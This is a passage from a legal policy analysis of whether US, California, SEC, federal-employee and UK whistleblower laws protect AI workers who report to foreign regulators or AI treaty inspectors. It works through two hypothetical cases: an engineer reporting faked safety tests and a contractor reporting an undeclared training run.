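A worker who was fired would have to complain to the Secretary of Labor before she could sue. If the secretary had not reached a final decision within 180 days, she could take her case to a federal court and have a jury. If the secretary rejected her complaint sooner, she could ask an appeals court to review the decision, but without a jury. This process would be awkward for a worker who had accused the government of breaking a treaty, because the secretary is a member of the President's cabinet.

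A worker would also have to file her initial complaint within 90 days, because the bill uses the complaint procedures of an aviation safety law with that deadline. The six-year limit that The Legal 500 describes is the longest a worker could have to file a lawsuit, and one who already knew the relevant facts would have three years.

### Foreign acquisition as the harm

Workers could also report an "AI security vulnerability" under the AIWPA, meaning a lapse in security that could let someone, "including a foreign entity", acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means". The bill's supporters presented it partly as a security measure. In the announcement that Capitol Releases reproduces, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called transparency in AI a "national security imperative".

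This definition does not fit treaty verification well. Inspectors from a rival country might need to examine a developer's servers, and an employee could reasonably fear that they would copy its models. The AIWPA would protect her if she told Congress about that risk, but it would probably not protect a colleague who told the inspectors that the developer had hidden a model from them.

The bill's aims do not rule out reports to foreign inspectors. The definition concerns the acquisition of technology, and a worker can describe a secret training run without handing over the model. The limits that Baker and colleagues proposed on what insiders may disclose would preserve that distinction. Without such limits, a worker who attached training code to her report could cause the harm that the bill encourages others to report. In that case, the protected disclosure would be a colleague's report about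 her to the FBI.

### The defence bill amendment

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed similar protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Supporters of smaller proposals often try to attach them to this bill because Congress treats it as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment, S.Amdt. 6115, "nearly identical" to the AIWPA. If it has the same list of recipients, it raises the same question about foreign agencies, but drafters could have restored the word "Federal" and still left the two texts nearly identical.

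Sayidali and colleagues also write that the defence bill version strengthens the federal approach by covering contractors and providing meaningful remedies. Neither would improve on the AIWPA, because its U.S. Senate text of May 2025 already covers current and former independent contractors and provides reinstatement and double back pay. The claim makes more sense as a comparison with SB 53, which they discuss just before it and which does not cover contractors.

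### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included whistleblower protections in a much larger proposal in June 2026. Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, has nearly the same list of recipients as the AIWPA. It also omits "Federal" before "regulatory or law enforcement agency".

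Section 113 offers slightly better arguments for protecting reports to a foreign agency. It omits security vulnerabilities, so its definitions no longer treat foreign acquisition as a harm to report. It also protects help with an investigation by "such an agency", meaning any agency on the list, without requiring the agency to be "appropriate". But the rest of the draft favours the employer. It tells a federal centre on AI standards to coordinate with "counterpart international institutions, partners, and allies", so its drafters named foreign and international bodies when they wanted to include them.

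Section 113 covers fewer kinds of wrongdoing than the AIWPA. It defines an AI violation only as a violation of federal law or related rules, and drops the AIWPA's provision on substantial and specific dangers. A worker whose company broke a treaty that Congress had not implemented would therefore have an even weaker claim to protection.

A cross-reference in section 113 may restore part of that provision. The section also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under the statute for federal employees, which includes reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A private engineer could argue that the reference has no purpose unless it lets her report those dangers too. Her employer could cite the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which describes section 113 as protecting reports of "a violation of federal AI law" and does not mention dangers.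 Even if she won, she would have to report to someone on section 113's list, because the cross-reference does not give her federal employees' wider choice of recipients.

The draft would create new federal laws whose violations workers could report. Large developers would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce's AI centre within 15 days. The draft does not limit training compute, so a company could comply with it and still exceed a treaty's threshold.

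Large developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", a private auditor with a right of access to staff and unredacted records. These auditors are the closest thing in the federal proposals to a treaty's inspectors, but section 113 does not list them as recipients of protected reports. To be protected, an engineer who told an auditor that her company had faked a safety test would have to argue that she was assisting a government investigation, or that the auditor was working for her employer. Because the list omits even these domestic auditors, a court is unlikely to read it as including foreign inspectors.

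### What would happen to state laws

Section 121 of the Great American AI Act draft would prevent states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This pre-emption of state law would end after three years unless Congress renewed it, while Section 113 has no end date.

Laws of general application would stay in force, including California's section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and the general rule in the Illinois Whistleblower Act. Whether those laws protect reports to foreign agencies would therefore remain open to argument.

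It is less clear whether SB 53's whistleblower section would remain in force. The section applies only to frontier developers, but it regulates how they treat employees, while the draft defines development as work on a model before release, such as training and evaluation. A court could uphold the protection from retaliation but suspend some of SB 53's other duties, which would leave employees with fewer violations to report. If the court suspended the whistleblower section too, California's safety staff would lose their protection for reporting catastrophic risks that involve no violation of law. Section 113 would replace that protection only if a court accepted the argument about the cross-reference.

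Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a narrower bill in July. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) says they developed it as part of the same framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with power to make rules for large developers. If Congress passed both this bill and the AIWPA, a worker would have an obvious regulator to approach, and breaches of the new rules would be AI violations.

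Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte's support, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law.

### Where the bills stand

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. The House version of the AIWPA, H.R. 3460, went to the Committee on Education and Workforce the day it was introduced in May 2025, and BillTrack50 (2025) lists that referral as its last action. The Senate bill went to the health, education and labour committee. In September, Grassley requested unanimous consent to pass it without a recorded vote, but any senator can block such a request by objecting.

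The defence bill offers the better chance, but time is short. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the House-passed version with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. This suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own version in mid-October. Senators would usually vote on an amendment like Grassley's when the full Senate considers the bill. Negotiators could still add the protections to the final text.

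Disagreement over military spending has slowed those negotiations. Senator Tim Kaine, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, told reporters that the defence bill and the spending bill would "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues described a bipartisan push to add tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China. Lawmakers who support those controls are unlikely to use the same bill to protect workers who send evidence to Chinese inspectors.

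Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends. The next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If the AIWPA has not passed by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it and start again in committee. They could define "agency" in the new version. Coons, who co-sponsored both the bill and the amendment, is the leading contender to chair the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. That committee would be the first to consider any AI treaty that a president sent to the Senate.

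## General whistleblower laws that reach foreign or international recipients

If the AIWPA's supporters have to reintroduce it next year, they could borrow from older laws that deal with recipients abroad. US securities law lets a regulator share a whistleblower's information with foreign authorities. The law for US federal employees protects most disclosures no matter who receives them, and British law protects a report to almost anyone if making it was reasonable. British law comes closest to protecting an engineer who writes directly to a treaty body, but she might not know whether it protected her until a tribunal decided her case.

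### How the SEC shares information abroad

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a whistleblower programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates America's financial markets. If a whistleblower's original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, she receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. She can claim the award anonymously through a lawyer, but must identify herself before the SEC pays.

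The statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, generally forbids the SEC to reveal information that could identify a whistleblower. But the SEC may share this information with certain other authorities, including "a foreign securities authority" and "a foreign law enforcement authority", if it decides that sharing is necessary to achieve the statute's purposes and protect investors.

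An American agency that receives the information must follow the same secrecy rules as the SEC. A foreign agency must keep it confidential on terms that the SEC considers appropriate. This partly answers the objection that a legislature cannot bind another country's officials, because the SEC can withhold the information until it gets a promise it trusts. But a foreign agency that broke its promise would probably lose little except the SEC's future cooperation.

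A treaty body would fit poorly into this arrangement, because it does not belong to any one foreign country and has no role in securities regulation or policing. The EU's AI Office more plausibly counts as a foreign law enforcement authority, since it investigates and fines companies. But the SEC would still have to conclude that sharing the evidence would protect investors, which would be hard to argue in a case about a secret training run unless the company had misled its shareholders. The SEC's commissioners, whom the President appoints, could also decline to share evidence that embarrassed the government, and the whistleblower could not force them to share it.

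An AI law could still name foreign recipients and make sharing conditional on confidentiality, as Congress did. The SEC can reveal a whistleblower's identity to a foreign authority without her consent, but an AI law should not allow this. European authorities generally need a whistleblower's consent to disclose her identity.

Whistleblower awards would be harder to copy because they depend on penalties, and an inspectorate that checks on states might never collect any. Congress also left foreign cases out of the SEC's award programme, so a whistleblower can earn a share of what the US Attorney General collects in a related case, but not of what a foreign regulator collects.

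For people outside the United States, the SEC is a foreign authority. AIWI notes that 20% of the SEC's awards in 2021 went to people abroad, so insiders evidently will report to another country's regulator if they trust it or expect a reward. Their protection from retaliation is much less certain. The SEC staff's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024) points out that Dodd-Frank does not specify whether this protection applies overseas. In *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens AG* (2014), a federal appeals court held that it did not and rejected a claim by a Taiwanese compliance officer who had worked for Siemens in China.

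### Why the SEC must hear first

Paul Somers complained to senior managers at Digital Realty, a company that owns data centres, about suspected violations of securities law. After the company fired him, he sued under Dodd-Frank, which offers whistleblowers double back pay and a quick route to court. In *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that he could not use this remedy because he had not told the SEC.

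The Dodd-Frank Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information "to the Commission", but it also forbids retaliation for disclosures that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects, including complaints to managers. Vanatko (2018) explains in *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*, an analysis for Congress, that the justices followed the definition. The reference to Sarbanes-Oxley still protected an employee who told both her managers and the SEC and lost her job for telling her managers. Reporting to both is common, since about 80% of those who received awards in 2016 had reported internally first.

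The SEC had long argued for a wider reading. In a 2016 brief, it warned that a narrow one could deny protection to people who went first to the Justice Department or to FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The Supreme Court adopted the narrow reading anyway. According to the Federalist Society's summary of the decision, reports to other federal agencies or to Congress do not count. If a report to the Justice Department alone is not enough, a report to only a foreign regulator or treaty body cannot be either.

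The SEC amended its rules in 2020 to match the decision. Under the text on FindLaw, an employee must report to the SEC in writing before her employer retaliates. She may complain to her manager first, but if the manager fires her before she writes to the SEC, a later report is too late to protect her from that firing.

This would be a bad model for an AI law. A drafter might add a treaty body to the list of recipients but leave a definition elsewhere that requires a report to an American agency. An engineer who contacted only the treaty body would then have no remedy, even though the statute listed that body.

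### Whether a report to the SEC protects a letter to Brussels

AIWI says that American insiders may have protection "under the SEC whistleblower program when reporting to the EU AI Office". They would have to follow a separate procedure, and their information would have to show that the company materially misled its shareholders.

The procedure is presumably to report to the SEC in writing. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco discovers that her company told investors its models had passed safety tests they had failed. She writes to the SEC and then sends the same evidence to the AI Office. Her employer cannot legally punish her for writing to the SEC.

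The letter to Brussels must qualify for protection separately. Under the SEC's rule, it must be a lawful act, relate to the same subject as her SEC report, and be connected with an activity that the statute protects. Those activities are giving information to the SEC, assisting its investigations, and making disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley or certain other laws require or protect.

Sarbanes-Oxley does not help her, because outside the company it covers only reports to federal agencies and Congress. Dodd-Frank also refers to a criminal law against punishing people who tell a law enforcement officer about a federal offence, but that law defines such officers as people who work for or on behalf of the US government. Her best argument would be that the SEC had asked her to speak to the AI Office as part of an SEC investigation.

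AIWI is therefore right that the report to the SEC is protected, and that also writing to the AI Office does not automatically forfeit that protection. But it is too optimistic if it means that the report to the AI Office becomes protected as well. If the company could show that it fired the engineer only because of her letter to the AI Office, she would probably lose. Reporting to both still has some deterrent value, since a company takes a considerable legal risk when it fires someone who has just written to the SEC.

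Many AI dangers would not qualify. Exceeding a treaty's compute limit does not violate securities law unless, for example, the company has told investors that it complies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes a similar limit on Sarbanes-Oxley, which may protect staff of publicly traded AI companies if they report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules.

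The SEC's rule against gagging whistleblowers may be the part of its programme most useful for an AI law. It bars anyone from impeding a person's direct communication with SEC staff about a possible violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to investors' advisers and business partners as well as employers, and the SEC can act even if the attempt to silence someone fails. The SEC has used the rule against privately held companies, which matters because many AI developers are private.

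The SEC has also objected to agreements that allow reports but require employees to tell the company about them. In 2023, the games company Activision Blizzard agreed to pay $35 million to settle SEC charges, one of which concerned separation agreements that required former employees to notify the company if an agency asked them for information about a complaint.

The existing rule protects only communications with the SEC, so a company could still try to enforce a confidentiality agreement against an engineer who wrote to EU officials. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to put a similar ban into the AIWPA. Extending that ban to cover treaty inspectors would be valuable, because a company that had to be told about every contact with them could easily identify who had spoken.

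### Federal employees can choose any recipient

An engineer who works for the US government has more protection than one who works for an AI company. Suppose a tester at the Department of Commerce's AI centre finds that a developer has lied about a model's dangers. The "any disclosure" rule in the Whistleblower Protection Act would protect her if she sent her evidence to a treaty body or foreign regulator, unless one of the Act's two secrecy exceptions applied.

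One exception covers disclosures "specifically prohibited by law". The leading case involved Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal. In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration warned marshals about a hijacking plot and then cancelled some of their overnight missions to save money on hotels. MacLean told a reporter, and the agency reversed the decision after protests in Congress. It later fired him for disclosing sensitive security information, which its regulations prohibited.

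In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held, 7–2, that the exception did not apply. The word "law" in the exception did not include agency regulations, and the statute requiring the agency to make secrecy rules did not itself prohibit MacLean's disclosure.

The Department of Commerce therefore could not remove the tester's protection by issuing a regulation against talking to foreign inspectors. Congress could do so by statute, and some existing statutes might apply. One makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal companies' trade secrets without legal authority. The Logan Act might also apply if she wrote to a foreign government.

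The other exception covers information that an executive order makes secret. The President issues these orders, so a government that was breaking a treaty would control much of the exception. President Obama's 2009 order on classification bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law. But an employee who decided for herself that someone had misused classification would risk her job and possibly prison.

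She could still take classified evidence to her agency's inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. Both are part of the government she would be accusing, and neither could send the evidence abroad without legal authority. The Act also excludes the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence bodies, whose staff have separate, narrower rules. Those agencies might well run or protect the most sensitive AI projects.

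Gitau and colleagues point out that the Act covers violations of "any law, rule, or regulation" without distinguishing federal from state law. They want the AIWPA to cover state AI laws too. A federal employee could argue that "any law" includes foreign law or a treaty, but her opponent would again cite *Small v. United States*, so she would usually do better to describe the danger to the public.

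Congress could likewise omit a list of permitted recipients from an AI whistleblower law, but it would have to replace the secrecy exceptions. Officials mark government secrets as classified under rules that apply across agencies, so an employee normally knows which documents she may not reveal. Private companies have no equivalent system. If a law protected "any disclosure" by their staff without limits, an engineer might claim protection after sending a model's weights to a foreign ministry as proof of a violation. The limits on disclosure that Baker and colleagues propose could replace the secrecy exceptions.

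Congress has been cautious about extending the open rule. Gitau and colleagues cite a separate statute for employees of federal contractors as a precedent for protecting outside evaluators. That statute covers people outside the civil service, but it only protects reports to a closed list of recipients, including Congress, inspectors general, contract managers and the Justice Department. An engineer at an AI company who worked on a government contract could use it to report to those recipients, but not to a treaty body.

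Federal employees can also refuse an order that would require them to break the law, a protection Gitau and colleagues would like to copy. The AIWPA would protect an engineer who reported a hidden data centre, but does not expressly protect one who refused to help build it. If Congress had made the treaty's limits binding on companies, adding the right to refuse would let her decline the work without first finding a permitted recipient for a report.

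### Britain's tiers

The United Kingdom has protected whistleblowers in most industries since 1999. Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a listed failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, danger to any individual's health or safety, or deliberate concealment of any of these. She does not have to show that 50 people might die, and she can report a failure that is only likely to happen.

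Under British law, the reported failure can occur in Britain or abroad, and any country's law can apply to it. An engineer in London could therefore report a breach of SB 53 or the EU's AI Act as a breach of a legal obligation, whereas California's section 1102.5 covers only breaches of American law.

A treaty limit would be harder to fit into this category. The Act refers to the law of "any other country or territory", which does not naturally include international law, and a treaty normally places no duties on British companies until Parliament implements it. But the engineer could rely on the health or safety category if she reasonably believed that the training run was likely to endanger someone.

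A worker can report to her employer or a legal adviser without meeting further conditions. She can also report to the person responsible for the failure, if that is someone other than her employer. A researcher at an evaluation company could therefore tell an AI developer about a fault in its model, and her employer could not lawfully punish her for it.

Section 43C also allows protected reports to foreign inspectors if the employer has authorised a procedure for making them. A worker who uses the procedure has the same protection as if she had told her employer. The staff visits that Baker and colleagues propose might count as such a procedure, since the company would send every employee to meet the inspectors. An AI law could borrow this rule and require developers to authorise the procedure, because a company with something to hide could otherwise refuse.

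The next tier consists of prescribed persons, mostly regulators, whom a minister designates by order for particular subjects. A worker who reports to one of them must reasonably believe that her allegation is substantially true and that its subject falls within the recipient's remit. She keeps her protection if she makes an honest and reasonable mistake about the remit, but this tier does not cover her if the recipient was not a prescribed person.

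The wording of section 43F does not limit the minister to British bodies, so a minister could apparently designate a treaty body without a new act of Parliament. In a recent domestic example, the regulator of private security firms joined the list of prescribed persons (Security Industry Authority, *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place*, 2026). A minister signed the order on 28 April and it reached Parliament on 1 May (UK Parliament, *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026*, 2026).

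This power would be useful under a treaty that created new inspection bodies, because the government could add each one quickly. It would not help much if the government wanted to evade the treaty, because the minister could decline to make the order.

### A foreign regulator under sections 43G and 43H

A British worker who reports to someone outside the earlier tiers can still have protection under section 43G. She must reasonably believe that her allegation is substantially true, and she must not be acting for personal gain. She must also meet at least one of these conditions:

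- she reasonably believes that her employer will harm her if she reports internally or to a prescribed person;
- no prescribed person covers the matter, and she reasonably believes that someone is likely to conceal or destroy the evidence if she tells her employer;
- she has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.

Finally, it must be reasonable in all the circumstances to make the disclosure. A tribunal looks in particular at who received it, how serious the failure is, whether it is continuing or likely to recur, and what happened after any earlier report. It also considers whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else.

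An engineer in London could have a strong case for whistleblower protection if she told her manager about faked safety results for a model on sale in Europe, the manager did nothing, and she then wrote to the EU's AI Office. The AI Office can investigate the company and has promised to keep whistleblowers' information confidential.

An engineer who wrote to the SEC might have weaker protection under British law. If she hoped for a large award, her employer could argue that she was acting for personal gain.

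A treaty body would be a reasonable recipient if Britain had joined the treaty and the body had secure procedures and the power to seek an inspection. A report to a rival state's military ministry would be much harder to defend because, although the ministry might act quickly on the evidence, it might also use the company's secrets for itself. The same test would therefore give different answers for different foreign recipients, which neither a closed list nor an "any disclosure" rule can do.

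Section 43H covers failures "of an exceptionally serious nature". A worker who reports one does not need to have gone to her employer first or to fear retaliation. She must still reasonably believe that the allegation is true, must not be seeking personal gain, and must act reasonably, particularly in choosing whom to tell. A secret attempt to train a model that the engineer believed could escape control would probably qualify. A training run slightly above a compute limit might not, although she could argue that hiding it from inspectors made it far more serious.

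A British tribunal has protected an employee who reported to an international organisation. DynCorp's British subsidiary employed Kathryn Bolkovac, an American police officer, and sent her to the United Nations police mission in Bosnia. In 2000 she emailed UN officials and colleagues about the trafficking of women for prostitution and the involvement of international personnel. The company dismissed her the following year and accused her of falsifying her timesheets. In 2002 an employment tribunal in Southampton found that the company had actually dismissed her for her protected disclosures, and it later awarded her about £110,000.

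Her case would be of limited help to an AI engineer. She emailed officials of the mission she was serving in, who were much closer to her work than an outside inspectorate would be. One tribunal's decision also does not bind another.

The reasonableness test would be useful in an AI law, but a worker would have to predict how a tribunal will weigh several factors, and she may already have lost her job by the time she learns the answer. American employers would probably litigate every factor. A law could reduce this uncertainty by naming the treaty body as a permitted recipient and keeping the test for recipients that legislators did not foresee.

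British law also does not protect a disclosure if the worker commits an offence by making it (section 43B). Many reports about secret state projects would breach the Official Secrets Act and so lose protection, no matter how serious the danger or how suitable the recipient.

The National Security Act 2023 also makes it an offence to disclose certain trade secrets without authority in order to benefit a foreign power, so the risk depends on who receives the report. The Act defines foreign powers as governments, their agencies and similar bodies, which does not clearly include an international secretariat. An engineer would therefore take less risk by writing to a treaty body than to one of its member states. But the draft by Scher and colleagues would require its technical body to pass everything it received to the United States and China, and a prosecutor could argue that the engineer knew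 who would benefit.

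## Two test cases run through the laws

An engineer fired for writing to the EU's AI Office today would probably lose a retaliation claim, mainly because the recipient is abroad. A contractor fired for writing to the inspectors of a future AI treaty would probably lose too. He would have the same problem, and would also struggle to show that the wrongdoing he reported was of a kind the law covers and, in California, that the law applies to him at all.

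### An engineer writes to the AI Office

Suppose the AI Office asks an American developer how it tested a general-purpose model that it sells in Europe. The developer replies that the model gave no useful help to people trying to make biological weapons. An engineer in San Francisco ran those tests and knows that the model did give useful help. She sends the real results through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. Her employer works out who sent them and fires her.

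The AI Office could check her account. It can evaluate general-purpose models itself, according to Latvijas Banka's *Single Information Platform to support AI Act implementation*, and the AI Act allows fines for misleading answers to a request for information.

Under SB 53, she is a covered employee on almost any reading, because she tests for catastrophic risk. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids a company to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models, with no exception for statements to foreign regulators. The bill excuses a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time. She would not have to disprove that excuse, since she needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law.

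California's ban, however, applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. A lie about a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore break EU law without breaking the ban. She would then have to show that the model posed a catastrophic danger.

Even if the model is large enough, SB 53 does not protect her report because of its recipient. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally, which might help an employee whose job is on the edge of the definition of "covered employee", but they are unlikely to read "a federal authority" as including an office in Brussels.

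Section 1102.5 gives her a better chance if the lie violated SB 53, but the AI Office would have to count as a "government or law enforcement agency". California's official workplace notice, the Division of Labor Standards Enforcement's *Whistleblowers Are Protected* (2021), encourages employees to notify "an appropriate" agency, though section 1102.5 does not use "appropriate" before "government". Her employer could argue that the appropriate agency for a breach of California law is in California, and she could answer that it is the agency the company lied to. The notice carries little legal weight either way, and her employer still has the better argument.

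Her later messages might be better protected than her first. Section 1102.5 also covers giving information to a "public body conducting an investigation", and the AI Office would be closer to that if it opened an investigation and sent her questions through the tool's inbox. But the company could say that it fired her for the first message.

Under the AIWPA, if Congress enacted it, the recipient would raise much the same question, but it would be harder to show that the law covers the subject of her report. Lying to a European agency does not by itself violate US federal law, and SB 53 is a state law, so she would have to argue that her employer had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. AIWI, comparing the bill with best practice, treats the "appropriate response" wording as a limit on what workers can report. She would have a good argument if the company had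 released the model without fixing the problem. But if it had added effective safeguards and lied only about the earlier tests, it might have responded appropriately to the danger despite deceiving the regulator.

The Whistleblower Directive covers the subject and the recipient of her report. It is unresolved whether a European court could enforce it against an employer in California, but Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the directive for AI workers, say that EU law must govern the working relationship.

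She would be safer sending the test results to California's attorney general, the only official who can sue for SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If she also wrote to Brussels, a court order against retaliation could not stop the company from disciplining her for conduct unrelated to her claim. The company would say that the message to Brussels was unrelated, and she would reply that it used the same evidence to report the same lie.

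### A contractor reports an undeclared training run

The second case is hypothetical. Suppose the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues is in force, but no legislature has changed its whistleblower laws. A self-employed technician maintains the cooling system at a data centre that is not on the treaty's register. He sees about 1,000 AI chips running at full load for 30 days and tells the treaty body. The operator cancels his contract.

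If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of the rated speed of an Nvidia H100, the total is:

1,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. This run exceeds that limit by about 4% and passes it only about a day before the run ends. If the chips had averaged 3.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run would have stayed just below the limit. A cooling technician has no way to measure the difference.

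His report would reveal a violation even if his estimate of the run's size were wrong by a factor of ten. The draft requires advance approval for any run above 10²² operations, which these chips would perform in about seven hours. If the chips are H100s, the site also has more than 60 times the computing power of the largest cluster that may stay unregistered.

Inspectors might well need his help. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, but they are unsure about those with 1,000.

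Yet the run may pose no immediate danger, since it is smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek's V3. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect current methods to produce dangerous models. The operator's lawyers could cite that choice against him if he had to prove a danger.

California's laws would not help him. SB 53 excludes contractors, and the run is about 1% of the size that would make its operator a frontier developer. Section 1102.5 protects only employees. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that he is really an employee. If a maintenance firm employed him, the section could protect him against that firm, and the stolen ring case suggests that the firm need not be the wrongdoer. But the section would still not cover the subject of his report unless Congress had implemented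 the treaty, and it probably would not cover the recipient.

The AIWPA would cover him as an independent contractor, but he would have the same two problems. Its provision on dangers would hardly help him because the model is so small.

The EU's directive covers him too, and it would also cover a subcontractor's security guard at the site. The subject of his report is again a problem, because none of the areas of law listed in the directive's first chapter clearly covers a limit on training. Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether workers can report risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model.

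If the data centre were in Britain, he might be able to justify writing to the treaty body as reasonable in the circumstances. He would first have to show that he was a "worker" and not a business with its own clients. He would also need a reasonable belief that the run endangered someone or broke a legal obligation.

The table applies each law to the direct reports described above. "Unclear" means the worker has a serious argument, but in both of the engineer's unclear cases her employer has the better one.

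| Case and law | Person | Subject | Recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer: SB 53 | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Unprotected |
| Engineer: section 1102.5 | Covered | Covered if the lie broke SB 53 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Engineer: AIWPA, if enacted | Covered | Covered if the company left a danger unaddressed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Engineer: EU directive | Not covered under a Californian contract | Covered | Covered | Unprotected |
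| Contractor: SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unprotected |
| Contractor: section 1102.5 | Probably not covered | Not covered without an implementing law | Probably not covered | Unprotected |
| Contractor: AIWPA, if enacted | Covered | Not covered without an implementing law | Probably not covered | Unprotected |
| Contractor: EU directive | Covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Unprotected |
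| Contractor: British law | Unclear | Unclear | Covered if reasonable | Unclear |

### If he tells his own regulator first

In Europe, the contractor's legal position would improve from unprotected to unclear, or perhaps better, if he reported first to a national authority or the AI Office. Both are permitted recipients, and a technician who finds an unregistered AI project could reasonably think the AI Act covers it, even if a lawyer would doubt it.

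Much would depend on the country. Koivula and Koch report that every member state had adopted an implementing law by July 2025, but that the European Commission had found the subject coverage or the protection from retaliation inadequate in several of these laws. When they wrote, Ireland had not designated a regulator to receive reports about AI, but a contractor there could have gone to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, a general office for whistleblowers.

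The AIWPA would protect reports to an American regulator, but the problem with the subject of his report would remain. California lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services. An undeclared run that has harmed nobody is unlikely to be such an incident, and SB 53 would not stop the operator from cancelling his contract for reporting to that office.

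Going to a regulator first also causes delay. Suppose he noticed the run on its tenth day and used the AI Office's tool. The office has 14 working days, or nearly three weeks, to decide whether it can handle a case, so he might hear back just as the run finished.

### If he answers an inspector's questions

The draft treaty's interview programme is for researchers, so a cooling technician would more likely meet inspectors when they visited the data centre. They might ask him for the month's temperature and electricity readings.

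Section 1102.5's wording fits this case best, but the section does not protect independent contractors. The AIWPA does, though the contractor would be safest under it if an American official asked the questions.

He may also not know that the readings matter. That would be a bigger problem under the EU's directive than under the AIWPA, even if the AI Office carried out the visit. The directive protects people who report information on breaches, and he may not see a temperature log as a sign of one.

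In Britain, the operator could make the inspectors a permitted recipient by authorising staff to speak to them, but the technician would still have to reasonably believe that the readings tended to show a danger or another listed failure.

### If his government runs the project in secret

He would be worst off if the readings came from a secret government project. If they were classified, sending them to a treaty body would probably be a crime, and none of these laws would protect him from prosecution.

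In the United States, the separate statute for staff of federal contractors might protect him if he reported to an inspector general or Congress. Those officials could investigate, but they would not have to tell the treaty body. The statute also has exceptions for intelligence work.

He might have to leave the country. The draft treaty provides for asylum, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states may have to amend or supplement the 1951 Refugee Convention before people persecuted for AI whistleblowing clearly qualify as refugees. They also point to a 1949 American law that lets the CIA admit up to 100 defectors a year, with their immediate families, for national security or intelligence reasons. That law might help a Chinese contractor who reported a Chinese project to Washington, but an American who reported an American project to Beijing would need China to offer something similar.

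### The laws against the six requirements

None of these laws names a treaty body as a permitted recipient or makes a treaty breach reportable in itself. British law can protect a report to such a body, but the worker has to persuade a tribunal that reporting there was reasonable. None of the laws reliably protects a person who tells foreign inspectors about her own government's secret project. The directive offers partial protection by letting a worker report a civilian case to the AI Office.

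The laws differ most in whom they cover. The directive and the AIWPA cover contractors and suppliers' staff, the people most likely to notice a hidden data centre. SB 53 covers only a developer's safety staff, and section 1102.5 covers only employees. For people who answer inspectors' questions, section 1102.5 has the broadest wording about who can receive the information, but the AIWPA's requirements are easier to meet for someone who does not know why the answer matters.

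Unlike the European system, the AIWPA's text, published by the U.S. Senate, creates no reporting channel and does not require anyone to keep a whistleblower's name secret. It would therefore help a worker mainly after her employer had punished her.

An amendment that only added foreign recipients would therefore help the engineer much more than the contractor. She would have a strong claim if SB 53 listed the AI Office. Even if every law in the table listed the treaty body, the contractor would still have to show that he was allowed to report an undeclared but apparently harmless training run.

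## Amendments that would protect reports to a treaty body

To protect a contractor who reports an undeclared training run to a treaty body, a legislature would have to add that body to the list of authorized recipients, make breaches of the treaty reportable, and protect people who answer inspectors' questions. It would also have to stop employers from using contracts to silence staff. Governments would want to keep model weights and chip designs out of the reports.

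### What reformers ask for

The most detailed proposals for improving the AIWPA come from Gitau and colleagues, who wrote in July 2026 for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank. They want Congress to add state regulators and attorneys general to the recipients of reports under the bill, so that workers can report violations of state AI laws. They would also protect public disclosure when official channels fail, but they propose no foreign or international recipient.

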